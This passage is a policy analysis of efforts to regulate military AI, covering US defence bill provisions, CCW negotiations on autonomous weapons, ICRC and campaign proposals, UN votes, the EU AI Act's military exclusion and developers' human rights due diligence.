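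Some of the draft comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, titled the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would require weapons and AI systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That phrase makes clear who answers for an attack, but it may not change how anyone carries one out, since commanders are already responsible.

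The draft was not modeled on two stricter bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban offensive fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that she had no co-sponsors when she announced it and planned to offer parts of it as amendments. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would also regulate semi-autonomous weapons, including those that use AI to rank or recommend targets.

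The House committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to update its own policy, with more freedom over the content. But the update would have to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including software for developing targets. In the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said this would be a "big change".

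| Text | Autonomous weapons | Targeting software | Surveillance in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Lethal force needs "appropriate" human judgement and supervision; one-year waivers | Not covered unless part of such a weapon | Needs an individual legal basis, whatever the data's origin |
| Coons-Reed bill | Lethal force needs "appropriate" human judgement; reviews required by law | Coverage unclear | Needs a warrant, unless another law allows it |
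| Senate committee draft | Similar, with manual control and targeting records | Coverage depends on the exceptions | Restricted, but less specifically than in rival bills |
| House committee version | Pentagon updates its policy | Pentagon writes guidelines | Not the subject of the update |

A law that applied the Senate's record-keeping duties to the software the House wants to cover would address the hard cases better than either version alone, because it would combine the Senate's better requirements with the House's better scope.

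The Senate committee approved its whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly voted against it, but the bill authorises about $1.15 trillion of spending, so their votes are poor evidence of what they thought of the AI provisions. The House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate's bill had got no further than a motion to begin debate, which LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records on 27 July. Negotiators then combined the two bills, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the combined text on 8 December. The negotiators could change or drop any of the summer's AI provisions, and their text still had to become law.

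### The general AI bills

Congress also has three broader proposals on the most capable AI models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their definitions and any national security exemption would determine whether they cover a model built only for the Pentagon. The proposals mainly aim to control what developers build and release, so even without a defence exemption, approving a model's release would not settle whether an officer may use it to choose targets.

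### Should Congress legislate?

A statute would change the meaning of "lawful", which no developer can do alone. The same limit would then apply to the military's use of AI from every supplier that has signed an "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon could not avoid the limit by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google, and no developer would lose business by insisting on it. A statute would also address the Pentagon's complaint that unelected executives were making public policy.

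Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a similar case to the armed services committees in June, arguing that without a law, defence contractors, technology companies and officials will write the rules. Slotkin blamed Congress, telling Pentagon nominees at a hearing that they had "really no law" to follow and that this was not their fault. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to legislate through the defence bill.

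The Pentagon says it already respects the limits Slotkin wants. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. But Parnell's answer does not address purchased data, and "without human involvement" excludes almost no weapons, since somebody always decides to launch them.

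The better argument against a statute is that Congress is slow. William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but warned that the hard part would be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improves. A rule written for 2026 models might keep a safer weapon out of use in 2029. Slotkin's waiver would partly address this problem. So would putting permanent duties, such as keeping records, in the statute and leaving technical standards to regulations. The argument applies less to surveillance, because better models make surveillance more dangerous.

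Some critics have the opposite worry, that these bills would approve more than they forbid. Responsible Statecraft quotes one, González, who called it "misleading" to suggest that the legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. The Coons-Reed bill supports this view, since its first instruction to the Pentagon is to use as much AI as practicable. A weak statute could also hurt a developer that wants stricter terms, because the Pentagon could reply that Congress considered the matter and chose a lower standard.

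Some developers have more to gain from legislation than others. Amodei said in February that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which is close to asking Congress to act. OpenAI wanted the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and a statute would come closer to that than separate contracts do. A developer that has won business by accepting fewer restrictions has less to gain from a statute. At the White House in September, the executives presented safety as something the industry could manage together, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said they were "moving together as one". Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation and that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, called consensus on it "elusive". Limits on the military's use of AI have a better chance of becoming law than general AI rules because they can be included in a defence bill that Congress feels obliged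 to pass.

Slotkin's bill sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue, so enforcement would fall largely to the committees that oversee the Pentagon. The dispute over the unreleased Minab findings is a discouraging precedent. The targeting records in the Senate draft would at least give those committees something specific to demand after a future strike.

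## International rules on autonomous weapons and military AI

A treaty could bind many countries' armed forces, whichever developer supplied them, while a law passed by Congress would bind only the United States. The main talks on such a treaty take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 those states agreed to spend two more years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

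### How the CCW works

The CCW was created in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Each of its five protocols covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol binds only the states that accept it.

States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and moved the talks to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The group's chair drafts a report, and the member states adopt it by consensus, so it passes only if nobody objects. Under its mandate for 2024 to 2026, quoted by the United Nations (2025), the group was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature".

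A state that wants no treaty can therefore object to the group's mandate, its report, the opening of negotiations and the finished text. Such states are also active in the talks. Eight of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session did not support a binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

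The argument for consensus is that it keeps the strongest military powers in the talks, and a treaty they ignored would restrain little. The drawback is that the least willing state can set the pace. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, published in Ethik und Militär, criticises "continued abuse" of the rule and favours a more inclusive forum. Governments have already negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

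### What the expert group agreed

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

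According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between targets that people choose and targets that a system selects. If officers pick out a particular tank formation, a weapon sent against it may fall outside the definition. If they authorise attacks on any tank in a valley, the weapon selects which ones to hit and the definition applies.

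Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that feeds data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, since the battery can fire without it. Sari thinks the new wording is looser and could cover sensors and software spread across a network, although the chair said the meaning had not changed. Sari's reading would undermine OpenAI's argument that running its models only in the cloud keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons, because a model on a distant server that picked a drone's targets would be one of the components "operating together" with the drone.

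The draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It would also forbid attacks on civilians with such weapons, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Nearly all of this is already illegal with any weapon, but the clause on unpredictable effects is still useful because a military lawyer could cite it against a system whose behaviour nobody can forecast. The draft does not ban weapons that target people.

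Its restrictions are more specific. States should:

- keep each system under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a system can carry out on its own
- stop a system from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning as it operates
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
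- confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

The phrase "military objects" could be read strictly to rule out attacks on soldiers, because people are not objects. But the draft's stated reason for the limit is to protect civilians, and a state that wanted to attack soldiers would probably read the phrase as "military objectives", the usual legal term, which includes soldiers. All five measures are also weaker than the prohibitions because they use the word "should".

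The draft presents these measures as ways to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording is closer to the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive than to the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want, though it does include the word "control". At the March session the American delegation objected to "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The states reached consensus on the wording, but just before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that references to judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

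In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the talks' final report understated the progress states had made but gave them enough to start negotiating a treaty.

### Duties on states and duties on companies

The December draft places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but none on companies by name. One sentence requires the prohibitions and other measures to be taken into account in the "design, development, and use" of these weapons. Developers do much of that work, but the sentence does not specify who has to comply.

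A treaty based on the draft would still affect developers through their governments. States would have to prevent violations by people under their jurisdiction. They should also test each weapon in realistic conditions and reduce bias in its data, which they could hardly do without the supplier's help. Procurement is the most likely route, because that is when a defence ministry tells a supplier what human control the product must allow. SIPRI and Canada's defence department held a briefing on this subject during the March session, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

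Developers would gain no new right to learn how an army uses their models, and outsiders would gain no right to inspect the models. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the September report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly by the time the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of them were CCW members, more than half of the total membership. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations, and Pope Leo had urged the states to move towards a ban.

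Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol ready in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Both proposals called for a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it.

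The conference kept the two-year timetable but dropped the commitment to a protocol. JURIST reports that the expert group is to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It also cited its earlier paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

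The Russian argument is partly right, because the law on distinction and proportionality applies to every weapon. But that law was written for people who make judgements during an attack. It does not settle how much of that judgement a commander can make hours beforehand, and armies that interpret it differently can all say they obey it.

Stop Killer Robots published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's figure is higher, at 130, because it includes every state that has expressed general support since the group began monitoring. Under the consensus rule, an objection could block agreement however many states were in favor.

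Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The Swiss government said the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty impossible. The ICRC (2026) said it "regrets" that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it delayed prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people.

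The Swiss are right that the new mandate is an advance, because the group can now write an instrument, where before it could only list possible elements of one. The critics are also right about its drawbacks. The United States and Russia gave up nothing, since either can block a binding protocol after the drafting as easily as it could in November. The delay also matters because militaries can adopt AI quickly. The Pentagon started using Claude in late 2024, and within about fifteen months it was using a targeting system that included the model in a war with Iran.

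### The Red Cross proposal and a developer's clause

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. It has asked them to restrict all other autonomous weapons. The table compares this proposal with the clause "no use in autonomous weapons" in a developer's contract.

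| Subject | ICRC proposal | Developer's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Ban | No use of this developer's model |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No use of this developer's model |
| Weapons that attack only objects, such as incoming missiles | Allowed, with limits on targets, area, duration and scale | No use of this developer's model |
| Places where civilians are present | Generally off limits to the weapons that remain legal | No separate rule |
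| Human supervision | People must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time | No separate rule |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who must comply | Every state that joins the treaty | One customer |

For weapons that attack only objects, the clause is stricter than the ICRC's proposal. Taken literally, it would keep the developer's model out of an automatic missile defence system, which the ICRC would permit under conditions and which may save lives. Anthropic's position is less strict, since it was willing to support missile defence.

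Amodei's and the ICRC's positions on autonomous weapons that target people appear similar, but their reasons differ. Amodei's public objection was about reliability, which better software would resolve. The ICRC objects to letting software and sensors replace a human decision about life and death, however good the software is.

One advantage of the clause is that a developer can adopt it immediately. The ICRC's October 2026 article title, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*, puts the responsibility on governments, but they have given themselves until 2028 just to produce a draft.

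Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, wants a treaty with nearly the same design. The campaign's 270 member organisations want to ban weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and to require such control over all other autonomous weapons. They call the attacks on people "digital dehumanization" because the weapon reduces a person to data. The ICRC's predictability test is easier to apply in a laboratory, but the campaign's test of human control would cover a weapon that behaves as predicted while giving its operator no chance to stop it.

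### Declarations and votes outside the CCW

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Among other things, endorsing states say that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that personnel should learn the limits of their systems and the danger of automation bias, and that militaries should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

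The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 states endorsed but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China both declined. Because that declaration was voluntary, the US refusal makes its case for voluntary norms in Geneva nine months later less convincing.

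The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, so a few opponents cannot stop it. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 a year later. In the latest vote, on 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution, Løvold reports. That vote was in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly. The resolutions are not binding, but they give supporters of a treaty evidence that they could bring many countries to a negotiating conference elsewhere if the CCW fails.

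A separate resolution of December 2024, passed by 159 votes to 2, concerned military AI beyond weapons. It asked the secretary-general to collect the views of governments and other organisations. The ICRC's submission of April 2025, which warned about decision support, was one of the replies. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions that followed as a new forum for setting international norms on the subject. So far, the forum has been used only for discussion.

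### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties directly on companies, but it does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private suppliers as well as ministries. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

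The main legal reason for the exclusion is that the EU's treaties leave member governments responsible for their own national security. The exclusion makes less sense as a judgement about risk. Once they take effect, the Act's requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight will apply to companies that sell software for ranking job applicants in Europe, but not to those that sell software for ranking bombing targets.

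The Act still requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks before anyone builds a particular system on top, and a model that a company offers to the public does not become exempt because an army also buys it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared the EU with 19 other places that have no developer at the technical frontier. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models, and only 22% of all the provisions they found were in binding law. Such an evaluation might show that a model invents facts or helps with cyberattacks, but not whether an officer had enough time to check the model's summary of a target file.

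### Why decision support falls between the instruments

If software had recommended the school in Minab as a target and an officer had approved the strike, the CCW definition would not apply, because a human would have intervened between selecting the target and attacking it. The table shows how the other instruments would treat such software.

| Instrument | Covers military decision support? | Binding? |
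|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group's text | Only where it operates together with an autonomous weapon | Undecided |
| Political declaration | Yes | No |
| REAIM documents | Yes | No |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | No, if the system is exclusively military | Yes |

The gap exists partly because the CCW regulates weapons, and a program that sorts documents is hard to describe as one. States would also give up more by restricting decision support, since many armies already depend on it, while relatively few have fielded weapons that choose human targets. Decision support also has no obvious feature to ban. The same program can help an officer find a missile launcher or notice a playground, and whether it leads to a wrongful attack depends on its data and on how carefully people check its results.

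Existing humanitarian law still requires the officer to verify the target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", though it is disputed whether that includes targeting software. Sari points out that under the September definition, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need such a review because it could contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting. This would include some decision-support systems, but not one whose output only ever goes to a person. Neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to the protocol.

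### The UN principles on business and human rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are addressed partly to companies. They cover decision support because they deal with harm to people, whether or not the product involved is a weapon. Under the principles, companies should respect humanitarian law as well as human rights in armed conflict.

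Companies are to carry out human rights due diligence, the process that Microsoft's shareholders want its board to report on. A company should identify the harm its business might do, act on what it finds, track whether the action worked and tell the public how it deals with the risk. What it should do next depends on its connection to the harm. A developer that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop and help to provide a remedy. If a customer commits the abuse and the developer's product is only linked to it, the developer should use its leverage to prevent further abuse. If it has too little leverage, it should try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

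For AI developers, the line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is hard to draw. If a military targeting cell unlawfully attacks civilians, a developer that adapted a model for the cell and sent engineers to help run it looks like a contributor. A developer whose general model reached the cell through a reseller may only be linked to the harm. Under "any lawful use" contracts, a developer might not know which applies because it cannot see how its model is used.

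Under these principles, Microsoft used its leverage properly when it cut off services to Unit 8200, though it acted late, after a review that had found nothing. Project Nimbus is harder to defend if, as reported, Google and Amazon agreed never to suspend service. Anthropic had a clear policy but no way to track whether the Pentagon followed it, so it could not complete the process either.

Nobody can sue a company just for ignoring the principles, and the UN has no power to punish it. But the principles do suggest that a developer should act before it signs a contract, when it has the most leverage to ask for targeting logs, incident reports and a right to suspend service. If a customer refuses any of these, the developer's due diligence should take that into account.
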